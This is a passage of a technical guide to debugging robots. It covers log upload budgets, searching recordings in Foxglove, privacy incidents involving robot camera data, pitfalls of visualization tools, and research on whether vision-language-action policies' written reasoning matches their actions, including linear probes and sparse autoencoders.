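| Full log | 30 TB | 69 days |
| Enlarged lightweight log | 252 GB | 14.0 hours |
| 30 snapshots of 40 seconds, full log | 125 GB | 6.9 hours |
| 48 random clips of 10 seconds, full log | 50 GB | 2.8 hours |

The last three rows add up to 23.7 hours, which barely fits into a day, so the backlog from an hour's outage would take three days to clear. Most of the lightweight log is camera frames. If the robots keep those until someone requests them, the log takes 4.3 hours instead of 14, and the total falls to 14 hours.

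The ten hours left over are enough to upload about 29 one-minute files of the full log. An engineer who needs only ten seconds of data still has to wait 21 minutes for the whole file, which is a reason to record shorter files or to store raw sensor data separately from small topics. Robots should also upload while they charge, because heavy Wi-Fi traffic can displace the messages they need for driving.

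### Finding the moment

A robot splits its recordings by size or time, so a single delivery may be spread over a dozen files. In Foxglove, a session groups one robot's files into a run, and an event marks a time range and stores its properties. For example, an event can mark a failed pick and record its severity. In *Data Search & Curation*, the April 2026 post announcing Foxglove's fleet-wide search, Macneil (2026) suggests using events to find every dropped item that followed a second grasp attempt.

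The search also covers values inside messages. To find the stopped warehouse robot, an engineer could enter:

`@device.name == robot-07 and /cmd_vel.linear.x == 0`

By default, the search combines matching messages into ten-second blocks, so a long stop doesn't produce thousands of results. But this query also finds all the time the robot spent at its charger. According to Foxglove's *Search*, a condition can only compare a recorded field with a value, so the engineer can't search directly for stops longer than ten seconds. An easier way is to have the robot publish how long it has been stationary and search that field.

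A search with several conditions on a list can return messages in which no single item meets all of them. Suppose an engineer wants messages in which the detector scored a person above 0.4, and writes one condition for the label and another for the score. Each condition matches if any item in the list satisfies it, so the search also returns a message with a person at 0.2 and a box at 0.9.

Foxglove can also search images by description, for example "traffic cone next to a trench". This can help find the people in dark clothing even if the robot's own detector missed them. Image search needs a Pro or Enterprise plan and works only on camera topics that an administrator has chosen for indexing. Foxglove's built-in agent can turn a plain-language request into a query. None of these methods can search recordings that never left the robot, so an empty result may only mean that the triggers and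 samples missed the event.

### How recordings have leaked

Robot recordings show faces, homes and workplaces, and each copy gives more people a chance to see them. In 2020, contract workers in Venezuela labelled pictures from the homes of people who were testing Roomba vacuum cleaners for the manufacturer, iRobot. The workers shared at least 15 of the pictures in social media groups, including one of a child and one of a woman on the toilet, according to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). The reporter told Marketplace that the pictures had gone to iRobot's servers and then to labelling companies such as Scale AI.

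iRobot answered that the testers had signed consent agreements. The agreements that testers showed the magazine allowed the use of images for machine learning, but didn't explicitly mention that people would look at them. (iRobot said that tests involving labelling had their own terms.) Nobody broke into anything here. The company passed the pictures on for training, and the same can easily happen to recordings that a team first collected for debugging.

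Employees can misuse footage too. Nine former Tesla employees told Reuters that between 2019 and 2022, groups of workers shared private and sometimes highly invasive footage from customers' cars over an internal messaging system (*Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars*, The Star, 2023). One of them said they could see inside people's garages (Fortune, 2023).

In February 2026, a flaw in DJI's servers gave one customer access to nearly 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries, as *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller and extracted the token that identified him as its owner. DJI's servers accepted the same token for the other vacuums, so he could open their live cameras and microphones and compile floor plans of strangers'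 homes. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it, and DJI told Popular Science that it had resolved the issue.

Encryption couldn't have prevented this, because the servers treated Azdoufal as a legitimate user and didn't check which robots he owned. Where the data was stored didn't protect it either. DroneXL (2026) had praised the Romo for keeping room maps on the device, but that didn't protect the live video, and the reports of floor plans suggest that the maps weren't safe either. DJI says it stores the data on servers in the United States, but TechSpot points out that Azdoufal reached it from Spain. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that later in 2026 he gained access to 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 of another company's active robots.

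Sometimes a robot sends data without its owner's knowledge. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. In a ten-minute capture, it sent reports of about 4.5 KB every five minutes without notifying the operator. The reports covered the battery, the temperature and torque of every joint, and the state of the robot's software. A longer paper, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), locates the receiving servers in China.

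The paper calls the robot a "trojan horse" for surveillance, which goes beyond this evidence. The researchers saw audio and video streams inside the robot but couldn't confirm that the robot transmitted them. They measured about 1 Mbps on the main connection, over 8,000 times what the reports would need, but don't explain the difference. One of them works for Alias Robotics, a company that develops security software for robots. The undisclosed reports are well documented, and an owner could look for similar ones by monitoring the robot's network traffic.

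### Remote viewing as a way in

The G1 also sends its camera images and laser scans unencrypted over the local network, so anyone on that network can intercept them. The design that makes ROS 2 robots easy to inspect also makes this possible. Foxglove Bridge, which connects a ROS robot to the Foxglove app, also leaves encryption off by default, according to ROS 2's documentation. That may be acceptable on a lab bench, but a team should turn encryption on when using a shared network.

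Foxglove made live viewing over the internet generally available in August 2026. Macneil (2026), in *Remote Access is generally available*, explains that the robot opens the connection to Foxglove's servers, so it needs no open port on the customer's network. The robot identifies itself with a token, and each viewing session uses short-lived credentials. Viewers can also send commands if the team has set up the robot to accept them, so a team that only wants to watch should leave commands off. According to Foxglove's guide, any member of the organisation with access to the robot can connect, so the list of members is worth checking regularly.

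### Protections and what they cost

Blurring faces protects bystanders even if a recording leaks, but it changes the evidence. A detector that missed a person in the original image may behave differently on the blurred one, so the engineer may not be able to reproduce the fault. Blurring also hides where the person was looking, which can matter after a collision. A team can give most people the blurred copy and restrict access to the original, though the original can still leak.

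Access control would have addressed the Romo case directly. Foxglove offers roles, single sign-on and separate projects for data that only some members should see. These restrictions slow investigators down, because somebody has to grant them access, perhaps at night after an accident, and a search won't find similar faults in projects they can't open. Encryption protects recordings on stolen disks and in intercepted traffic, but not from colleagues who are allowed to open the files. It also uses some processor time on the robot, and if the team loses the key, it loses the recording.

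Audit logs are more useful against misuse by colleagues, because they can record who opened a recording. They deter misuse more than they prevent it, and they can't detect somebody photographing the screen. They add little burden for investigators beyond logging their searches. Foxglove offers them only on Enterprise plans.

A company can also keep recordings on its own storage, but Foxglove still receives some of the data. If Foxglove runs the indexing, it copies the decoded message fields to its own storage, though not images or point clouds, according to its setup guide. Those fields can include every position the robot recorded. If the company runs the indexing itself, message contents stay with the company, but Foxglove still receives topic names, schemas and the full text of metadata records. One example in Foxglove's search guide looks up a recording by the driver's name in its metadata,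 so a team that follows it would send employees' names to Foxglove. Staff numbers would work nearly as well for an investigator, provided the company itself keeps the list matching numbers to names.

Deletion gives the most complete protection but deprives the investigator of the most information. It also has to include every copy. Foxglove's *Manage data* guide for self-hosted storage tells customers to delete recordings through Foxglove rather than directly from the storage bucket, because only Foxglove also removes all the associated data. Files that engineers have exported to their laptops or passed on for labelling remain until somebody finds and deletes them.

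## Viewing live and recorded data

A viewer turns messages into pictures that people can compare. In Foxglove, an engineer arranges panels in a layout, and each panel displays chosen topics in a particular way. Engineers can reuse a saved layout with later recordings, so a team can build one for each common kind of fault.

### What each view shows

| View | What it draws | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
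| 3D scene | Floor map, laser points, robot and planned path in one coordinate frame | Where did the robot place itself and the objects around it? |
| Camera image with detections | The picture with the detector's boxes and labels | Do the detections match the picture? |
| Plot | Numbers over time | When did a value change, and by how much? |
| State timeline | A coloured bar for each mode or status | Which mode was the robot in, and when did it switch? |
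| Map | Satellite positions on a street map or aerial photo | Where was the robot outdoors? |
| Diagnostics | The latest status of each component | Which component reports a fault or has gone silent? |
| Raw messages | Every field of one message | What exactly did the node publish? |

An engineer examining the stop in the warehouse aisle might start by clicking the point on the state timeline where "driving" changes to "stopped". The click moves playback to that time, and the other panels follow (Foxglove, *State Transitions panel*). The image then shows a shadow with a box labelled "person" around it, the 3D scene shows the supposed person in the middle of the aisle, and the raw message gives the confidence score.

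The diagnostics view sorts components by the severity of their status. According to Foxglove's *Using ROS Diagnostics in Robotics Operations*, a warning means that something is wrong but the system can still work, and an error means that the system will not work as expected. "Stale" means that no new status messages are arriving.

An engineer usually needs several views, because each leaves out some information. Campusano and Fabry (2015), in *From Robots to Humans*, point out that RViz draws the outline of an object from a laser scan but doesn't show its exact distance or angle. The raw numbers are no easier to use, because their robot's scanner delivers a list of 1,040 distances per scan, starting with the rightmost point. They built a display with labelled distance rings and a pop-up that gives each point's distance, angle and place in the list.

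### One playback time for all the panels

A single playback time keeps the panels aligned. Foxglove's *Playback* says that the app delivers messages to every panel in order of log time, the time when the robot recorded them. When an engineer jumps to minute 12 of a recording, few topics have a message at exactly that instant. A robot may publish its wheel data 100 times a second and its map once every 100 seconds. Most panels would be blank if they showed only messages from that instant, so Foxglove looks back for the latest message on each topic, even if it is several minutes old.

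The 3D scene also uses the measurement time. According to Foxglove's *3D panel* documentation, a laser scan appears when playback reaches its log time, but the panel places it using the transforms for the time in its header stamp.

The arrow keys move playback by 100 milliseconds, which skips two out of three images from a camera running at 30 frames a second. To see every image, an engineer can open the camera's topic in the raw messages view, which has buttons for the previous and next message. Foxglove's *Raw Messages panel* also describes a mode that highlights the fields that changed since the previous message.

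With live data, plots show the last 30 seconds by default. Users cannot click to a moment or step through messages, because there is no recording to jump back through. Log time is the time when the viewer received the message, unlike in recorded data.

### A layout for a two-metre position error

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving along an aisle towards an end wall, and its estimated position is two metres from its true one. The following layout would distinguish three common causes of this error.

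1. Open a 3D panel with the map as its fixed frame, and turn on the floor map, the laser scan and the robot. Check whether the laser points lie on the mapped walls. The panel's measuring tool gives the size of any gap.
2. Add an image panel for the front camera. A shelf number in the picture shows where the robot really is, whatever the map says.
3. Add a second 3D panel and choose "odom" as its fixed frame. Many ROS robots have this extra frame, in which the position comes from the wheels, sometimes combined with an inertial sensor. The localisation node supplies the transform between this frame and the map. Set the laser scan's decay time to ten seconds so that old scans stay visible.
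4. Plot the distance that the wheels report and the laser's distance to the end wall. In Foxglove, `/odom.twist.twist.linear.x.@integral` adds up the wheel speed into a distance. For a scanner like Campusano and Fabry's, with 1,040 points over 260 degrees, `/scan.ranges[520]` is roughly straight ahead.
5. Plot the position from the odom topic twice, once by log time and once by header stamp.
6. Add diagnostics for the localisation node, and a raw messages panel for /tf.

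The recording would then look like this for a stretch in which the wheels report 5 metres of driving:

| Evidence in the recording | Healthy run | Wheel slip | Wrong map | Late transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser points on the floor map | Fit everywhere | End wall 2 m too far away | Fit the shelves but not the walls | Fit everywhere |
| Ten seconds of scans in the odom frame | One thin line for the end wall | Several lines or a smear | One thin line | One thin line |
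| Distance to the end wall | Falls by 5 m | Falls by 3 m | Falls by 5 m | Falls by 5 m |
| Position by log time and by header stamp | Almost the same curve | Almost the same curve | Almost the same curve | Curves 1.3 s apart |

In the wheel-slip case, the wheels turned enough to cover 5 metres but the robot moved only 3, so its estimated position is 2 metres too far ahead. A wrong wheel diameter in the configuration would also make the two distances disagree, but that error would grow steadily from the start of the run, whereas slip appears suddenly, perhaps on a wet patch.

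Only the end wall shows the slip in the first panel. The shelves on either side run parallel to the robot's path, so if they have no gaps or corners, the scan fits them just as well two metres further along. The localisation node may fail to correct the error for the same reason. In a long aisle with no visible end, the scan could match the map perfectly while the robot is in the wrong place on the map, and only the shelf number in the camera image would show the error.

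The map is wrong because somebody moved a row of shelves two metres after the robot made it. The localisation node matches the shelves to their old positions, which puts the robot's estimated position and the scanned walls two metres off. An engineer can test this in Foxglove by editing a transform's offset to shift the scan against the map. If one shift aligns the whole scan, the position estimate is wrong, but if the shift that aligns the walls misaligns the shelves, the map is out of date. Other robots should then show the same mismatch in that aisle.

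A late transform is the hardest of the three to see in a recording. At 1.5 m/s, a pose that is 1.3 seconds old puts the robot about two metres behind its true position. During the run, a live viewer would draw the end wall two metres too near, and the error would disappear when the robot stopped. In a replay, the scene can look correct because Foxglove loads transforms from the whole recording in advance. The two curves from step 5 and the stamps in the /tf messages still show the delay if the clocks agree.

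### How a display can mislead

The same lookback that fills the panels can make old data look current. Foxglove displays every topic as if its last message still held. This works for a floor map but not for a detection, because the last box may still be on the image a minute after the detector crashed. Lichtblick also fetches earlier messages when the user jumps to a new time, according to its documentation. Rerun's state timeline has a similar weakness because each coloured band runs until the next change, according to Rerun's *Visualize state changes and events*. A program that logged "driving" and then crashed would still appear to be driving.

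Some views show the age of their data. The diagnostics view marks a component as stale after a set number of seconds without a message. In Foxglove's plots, the label under the cursor adds a note such as "0.4s ago" to older values. The documentation for the 3D and image panels describes no equivalent, so a raw messages panel is useful alongside them for checking the time stamp of anything important.

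Plots can also show a smooth change that isn't in the data. According to Foxglove's *Plot panel*, lines connect data points directly by default. Suppose the localisation node publishes nothing for four seconds and then reports a position two metres further on. The plot shows a steady slope of 0.5 m/s, which looks the same as slow driving. The "step" setting holds each value until the next one arrives, so the jump becomes visible. Showing a dot for each point would also help, but when the data is too dense to draw in full, Foxglove hides the dots until the user zooms in. Adding `.@timedelta` to the series is a safer check, because it plots the time between messages and would show a four-second spike.

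Detections often appear slightly late on a camera image. In the traced example, the detector needed 60 milliseconds, so its box would arrive about two frames after the image it belongs to. A person crossing at 1.4 m/s would have moved 8 cm by then, and an engineer might mistake the delay for an inaccurate detection. Foxglove's *Image panel* describes a setting that prevents this mismatch by drawing an image only together with detections that have exactly the same time stamp.

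That setting hides other problems. If the detector processes every third image, the panel shows ten frames a second even though the camera delivered thirty. If the detector stops, no new image appears and the camera seems to have failed. An engineer should look at the recording with and without that setting before deciding which component is at fault.

Viewers can also lose data. According to an older Foxglove release note, the app drops live messages above a size limit when a user returns to an inactive browser tab, to avoid a crash. Foxglove also says that Rerun's viewer discards the oldest data once it uses about 75% of the computer's memory, although users can change the limit. A gap on the screen therefore doesn't prove that the robot lost data, and the sequence numbers in the recording are better evidence.

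The most serious problem is that an overlay shows only what the detector found. If the detector publishes an empty list when it finds nothing, viewers can at least tell that it was running. If the recording includes rejected candidates, drawing them in a second colour would reveal a person who scored just below the threshold. To find a person the detector never proposed, somebody has to look at the camera image or notice laser points in the 3D scene that match no detection.

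A colour setting can hide obstacles from view. According to Foxglove's 3D documentation, using a custom palette for a floor map makes cells with a value of exactly 100 fully transparent. In ROS, 100 means a cell is certainly occupied, so the walls mapped with the most certainty would disappear from the display.

Remote viewing adds a delay that may not be visible on screen, because live log times start when the data reaches the viewer. With a delay of half a second, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s is 75 cm beyond the place shown. Video can lag further behind the 3D scene if the viewer's computer decodes it too slowly, though Foxglove displays an error that gives the lag in milliseconds. If the robot's clock is ahead of the viewer's, the coordinate frames can lag behind the other data, so Foxglove recommends sending the robot's clock time along with the data. To measure the full video delay, one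 person can hold a running stopwatch in front of the robot's camera while another compares the picture with a second stopwatch started at the same moment.

### Comparing five tools

| Tool | Live and recorded data | Needs ROS | Extensions | Sharing | Licence and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxglove | Both | No | Custom panels and converters in TypeScript | Team layouts, links to a moment, video export | Closed source; free plan, paid Pro and Enterprise plans |
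| RViz | Live; a separate ROS program plays recordings | Yes | C++ plugins | Configuration files | Open source, free |
| Rerun | Both | No | Logging code in C++, Python or Rust | Recording files, viewer embedded in a web page | Open source viewer, free |
| PlotJuggler | Both, mainly as plots | No | C++ plugins | Layout files | Open source, free |
| Lichtblick | Both | No | Extension system from Foxglove Studio | Layout files | Mostly open source, free |

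Most published comparisons come from vendors and need checking. Foxglove's 2025 comparison of RViz, Foxglove and Rerun lists the Foxglove bridge as a ROS 1 connection and directs ROS 2 users to the SDK, but the ROS documentation gives commands for installing the bridge on ROS 2. The 2025 comparison also describes Rerun as a desktop program, while Foxglove's separate comparison with Rerun mentions Rerun's web viewer. The separate comparison is the more accurate of the two, though Foxglove acknowledges in it that the page exists partly for search engines. Foxglove has also changed its plan names. The 2025 comparison lists Starter and Team plans, while Foxglove's current summary lists only Free, Pro and Enterprise.

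One version of Rerun's guide *Visualize state changes* warns that the state timeline is experimental and may change in incompatible ways, but another version opens without the warning. A team planning to rely on the timeline should check the documentation for its installed version.

RViz remains a good choice for one person working next to a ROS robot. Its interactive markers are handles in the 3D scene that a user can drag to move a target or an arm. Foxglove, by its own account, has no direct replacement for them. RViz is less convenient for recordings, because the user has to pause and jump around in a separate playback program.

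PlotJuggler suits numerical questions, such as whether a motor followed its commands. Rerun suits developers who don't use ROS and are willing to add logging calls to their code. Lichtblick's main attraction is a panel layout much like Foxglove's without an account or subscription. Its documentation still refers developers to Foxglove's pages for technical information, and those pages will describe Lichtblick less accurately as the two programs diverge.

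Foxglove is most useful when several people need to look at the same recordings, because a colleague can open a link and see the same layout at the same point in the recording. It requires an account, and the browser version fully supports only Google Chrome, according to the ROS documentation. Teams can also add extensions from other suppliers. In an example Foxglove published, the ros2_medkit extension shows a robot's fault list and repair commands next to the 3D scene. Its developers used it to diagnose and repair a simulated warehouse robot.

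### Do displays help people understand robots?

*Improving robot transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) tested whether a simple real-time display of a robot's decision-making helped untrained observers understand the robot. Some people watched a video of the robot online, and others watched it in person. In both settings, those who had the display understood the robot's behaviour substantially better. In one condition, however, better understanding was accompanied by a stronger impression that the robot was thinking, so a display can help people understand a robot's behaviour while distorting another belief about it.

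In the initial experiments of *The Muttering Robot* (2017), a robot spoke its choices of behaviour aloud, and observers' understanding improved about as much as with a real-time display. Speech could help a person who works beside a robot and can't watch a screen. But both experiments tested whether observers could tell what a working robot was doing, which is easier than finding out why a broken one failed.

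Studies with roboticists are closer to that task, though their evidence is weaker. *Advancing the Design of Visual Debugging Tools for Roboticists* (Ikeda and Szafir, 2022) compared the 3D viewer RViz, a 2D interface and augmented reality, which draws the robot's data over a view of the real room. The study used an object detection task and collected feedback from 24 roboticists. The three tools also differed in how they presented the robot's sensor data and state, so a preference for one might not be a preference for 2D, 3D or augmented reality itself. Feedback can guide a designer, but it doesn't measure how many faults people find.

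With augmented reality, the engineer would see the two-metre error directly, as virtual walls standing two metres from the real ones. But a 2022 survey, *Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interaction*, found only five papers that used augmented or virtual reality to improve robot debugging. Some of the systems it describes highlight the faulty part on the robot itself and show a symbol for the type of fault.

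Robots working together may each represent the world differently. *A Visual Analytics Approach to Debugging Cooperative, Autonomous Multi-Robot System* presents MOSAIC Viewer, which helps operators find where those representations disagree. The researchers developed it over a year with roboticists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and 12 roboticists found it faster and easier to use than their existing methods. The evaluation was qualitative and the tool was built for a particular group, so the study provides little evidence about general-purpose viewers.

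Campusano and Fabry report that their displays made programming significantly faster, but they had tested the displays only informally. They planned to have one group of developers program robots with the new displays and another with RViz, and compare the times. A similar experiment with planted faults instead of programming tasks would directly test whether a viewer helps developers find faults. No such experiment seems to have been published for Foxglove, Rerun or any other current viewer. The nearest evidence is the diagnosis experiment by Song and colleagues, in which trajectories helped with a few of the tasks that had not been solved using logs and traces.

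Recent experiments have tested AI assistance instead. *SPINE* (2026) tested an AI system that guides people through repairs, using faults that the researchers had planted in two kinds of two-armed robot. The comparison group already had a capable AI coding agent. On one robot, people with SPINE fixed more software faults and more faults that combined software and hardware. On the other, people fixed nearly every fault even without SPINE, and its main benefit was faster recovery. Versions of SPINE without robot-specific information, or without guidance on physical troubleshooting, still solved every pure software fault but left some hardware faults unresolved. The researchers ran few repetitions and used no naturally occurring faults. They also didn't test displays, so the results don't show whether an engineer with such an assistant still benefits from a 3D scene.

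## Inspecting a learned policy

A viewer can show the images that enter a learned policy and the motor commands that leave it, but there are no messages in between for it to show. Engineers can see more of what happens inside by recording the network's exact inputs and predictions, any explanatory text it generated, and its activations. The text is the easiest of these to read, but it can be a poor guide to what caused the action.

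### What a robot can log

The most important thing to record is the exact input the network receives. Software usually shrinks, crops and rescales each camera image first, and a mistake in that step doesn't show up on the camera's own topic. Differences between training and test images can also matter. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) reports one in *LIBERO*, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that many of the studies below use. In one part of LIBERO, the test scenes are darker than the training demonstrations, with a mean pixel value of 102 instead of 137. A person would see the same objects in both, but a network may react differently. The recording also needs the exact wording of the instruction and any joint readings that the network receives.

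Many policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and the robot executes only part of it. In the experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026), a VLA called π0.5 predicted 50 time steps at once, and the robot executed five before the next prediction. Suppose the gripper should have closed at step eight and the chunk included that command, but a new chunk replaced it after step five. An engineer who saw only the executed actions would conclude that the policy never predicted the command, so the log should contain the whole chunk and the number of steps executed.

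π0.5 starts each chunk from random numbers and refines them in ten rounds, so the log also needs those numbers or the seed that generated them.

The sizes below are for a policy like π0.5 with three cameras, at four bytes per number and one byte per colour value.

| Signal | Size per prediction | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Three input images of 224 × 224 pixels | 0.45 MB | What the network received |
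| Instruction and joint readings | Under 1 KB | Which task the robot had, and its pose |
| Chunk of 50 actions with 7 numbers each | 1.4 KB | What the policy planned beyond the executed steps |
| Written reasoning or current subtask | Under 1 KB | What the policy gave as its reason |
| One attention map, 768 × 768 weights | 2.4 MB | Which image patches a layer drew on |
| Activations of one layer | 6.3 MB | What information the network contained |

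An image patch with a high weight in an attention map may not have affected the robot's action. A better test is to cover the patch in the camera image, run the network again, and check whether the action changes.

The last row follows from the network's dimensions. π0.5 divides each image into 256 patches, and each layer of its vision-language network produces a vector of 2,048 numbers for every patch. For three images, each layer produces 768 × 2,048, or about 1.57 million, numbers. Swann and colleagues estimated that saving these numbers from one layer for 2,000 recordings, with 567,088 time steps in total, would take about 3.5 TB. A robot that makes four predictions a second would produce 91 GB an hour from one layer, and the vision-language network has 18 layers.

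Averaging the 768 vectors into one reduces the data to 8 KB per prediction, but it also mixes the bowl's patch with the background. Saving the inputs is usually better, because they are 14 times smaller than one layer's activations and engineers can recompute the activations from them later.

### Does the written reasoning match the action?

Some VLAs write a sentence or more of reasoning before they act, such as "slow down for the pedestrian". *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls this reasoning functional if it improves the robot's performance, whether or not it is also faithful, meaning that it reflects how the policy arrived at its action.

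The design of these networks allows the path to differ from what the written reasoning describes. In Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo, the part that produces the path uses the images and the car's recent motion as well as the written reasoning (*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, 2026). The images can therefore determine the path directly, regardless of the written reasoning.

Foutter and colleagues measured how often text and action agree. Their driving policy writes a scene description, a justification and a decision, then predicts a path. An AI judge checked five links:

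- between the scene and its description
- between the description and the justification
- between the justification and the decision
- between the decision and the path
- between the justification and the path

On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, all five links held in only 27.7% of cases. Further training that rewarded accurate paths raised this to 43.4%. Rewarding consistency as well raised it to 61.4% but made the path error about 4% larger. The judge agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the examples, depending on the link.

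Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that even full consistency wouldn't prove that the text caused the path, because a policy could compute the path from the images and write a fitting explanation alongside it. They also inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their policy responded correctly in both text and path, with the hazard as the reason, in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), against 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. Such a small difference is weak evidence that training for consistency helps with rare hazards.

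### Does the reasoning cause the action?

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning affects its actions by changing the text and keeping everything else the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They rewrote or deleted each model's reasoning, then had the model predict the path again from the same images. Because any rewording can shift the path a little, they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase that kept the meaning. They also blanked the cameras for comparison.

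The table shows the three models tested on the same 349 real driving events. The shifts are averages over the whole predicted path.

| Measurement | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path ended on the side the text stated | 66 of 74 | 59 of 121 | 71 of 155 |
| Shift after changing the stated decision | 0.26 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
| Shift after deleting the text | 0.67 m | 0.22 m | 0.01 m |
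| Shift after blanking the cameras | 2.58 m | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's text usually described its path correctly (on another dataset, the two agreed in 187 of 202 scenes). But changing the decision moved the path less than deleting the text did, so the content of the text seems to have little influence. With Alpamayo-1.5, changing the decision had the largest effect of the three, yet the original text predicted left or right no better than chance. An engineer therefore can't infer how much the text influences the path from how accurately it describes the path, or vice versa.

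Both measures have weaknesses. The side on which a path ends depends partly on the road, so a small nudge to the right on a road that bends left could be counted as contradicting the text. Blanking the cameras is an extreme baseline because it removes everything, including the road. Manalu and colleagues call the link between text and path weak, noting that even the most effective change to the text's meaning had only 19.46% of the effect of blanking. But that change, made to Alpamayo-1.5's text, moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres, which could put a car in the wrong lane.

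In another test, they edited the images to erase the object that a model had named as its reason. The model's new explanation no longer mentioned the object, but its new path sometimes contradicted that explanation.

Correcting a policy's reasoning does not always improve its actions. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to detect faulty reasoning as a policy writes it and to steer the words that follow. In Alpamayo 1.5, the share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and collisions in difficult simulated scenes fell by 30.4%. In DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, the share of correct statements about whether the gripper held an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the arm's success rate over 1,509 attempts hardly changed.

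Some of DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text does affect its actions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found that wrong object names in the reasoning lowered success by 20.8 percentage points. When the instruction named the wrong object, correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points. Object names probably matter because only language determines which object the robot should move in these tasks, whereas the cameras already show whether the gripper holds something. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang ran more than 25,000 trials on three other policies and found that vision dominated.

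The driving study *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) suggests that training can teach a model a shortcut. According to Manalu and colleagues' summary of the results, its models planned well without reasoning or images but planned less well without the other text in their input.

One alternative is to use the text for a defined purpose. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), a learned planner proposes candidate paths for a car, and separate checks remove or shorten those that conflict with facts a vision-language model has stated. An engineer can trace every such change to a particular statement. But one of these checks, a limit on how far the car could advance, improved driving mainly in scenes where the planner was already failing and made it worse elsewhere.

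A team that saves the exact inputs can test its policy by changing the stated decision, paraphrasing it, and comparing the predicted actions. Another check, from *Fast ECoT* (2025), is to cut the reasoning off early, force an action, and measure how far it differs from the original. Without such tests, engineers should treat the policy's written reasoning as a hypothesis to check against the images and the executed actions.

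### Linear probes

Activations are closer to the computation than the text is, but they need decoding. A linear probe is a simple model that reads one quantity from a layer's activation vector h. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the gripper holds the bowl, it computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. With h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, w · h + b is 1.5 and the probe gives a probability of 82%. For a quantity such as distance, the probe's estimate is w · h + b itself.

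Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" example higher than a randomly chosen "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained probes on π0.5 while it controlled a physical arm. On new attempts at two tasks, probes in the vision-language part of the network had median AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.992. But probes still reached 0.87 in an untrained copy, because the images and joint readings pass through that network too. A good probe score therefore shows that information is present, but not that the policy uses it.

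Changing a policy's activations can test whether a feature found in them affects its actions. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues studied how well linear methods separate features relevant to a policy's actions. Swann and colleagues report that Buurmeijer's team could also steer policies reliably by making small changes to the activations along the directions it found.

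### Sparse autoencoders

A probe only finds what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for structure without labels. It is useful because a layer represents more quantities than it has numbers, so each number mixes parts of several. The autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ x + bₑ)

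x̂ = b_d + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, and fᵢ(x) determines how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. A larger λ leaves fewer features on.

Ahmed and colleagues studied OpenVLA, another VLA, by rewriting its activation vectors of 4,096 numbers as 16,384 features, about 40 to 50 of which were active at a time. On one group of tasks, the reconstruction missed 22% of the variation in activations from new starting positions. If the cause of a failure lies in the missing 22%, inspecting the features won't reveal it.

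### How MIND names a feature

Ahmed and colleagues built their system, MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis), on these features. Before looking at any activations, they wrote a list of concepts. State concepts describe the situation, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". When the robot is simulated, the simulator's data show which concepts are true at each moment.

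MIND then compares when a feature fires with when a concept is true. Precision is the share of the feature's firings during which the concept is true, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences during which the feature fires. A name qualifies with a precision of at least 0.9, a recall of at least 0.05 and at least 50 firings. If several qualify, MIND uses the one with the highest recall.

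Suppose a feature fires 200 times, and the gripper closes next in 188 of those cases, giving a precision of 0.94. If the gripper closes next in 1,600 cases altogether, the feature's recall is about 0.12. The label "gripper closing next" is still accurate, although the feature misses most of the closures.

The name must then meet the same limits on new runs, where the feature must fire in at least five runs and no single run may account for more than half of the firings. For OpenVLA, the new runs used starting positions that MIND had not been trained on, plus a task that had not been used in any part of MIND. At the new starting positions, 15 to 31 features kept decision names and 13 to 28 kept state names, depending on the group of tasks. Under the same rule, none of the network's individual neurons received names, and neither did features from an untrained copy of OpenVLA.

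### Fixing a feature while the robot runs

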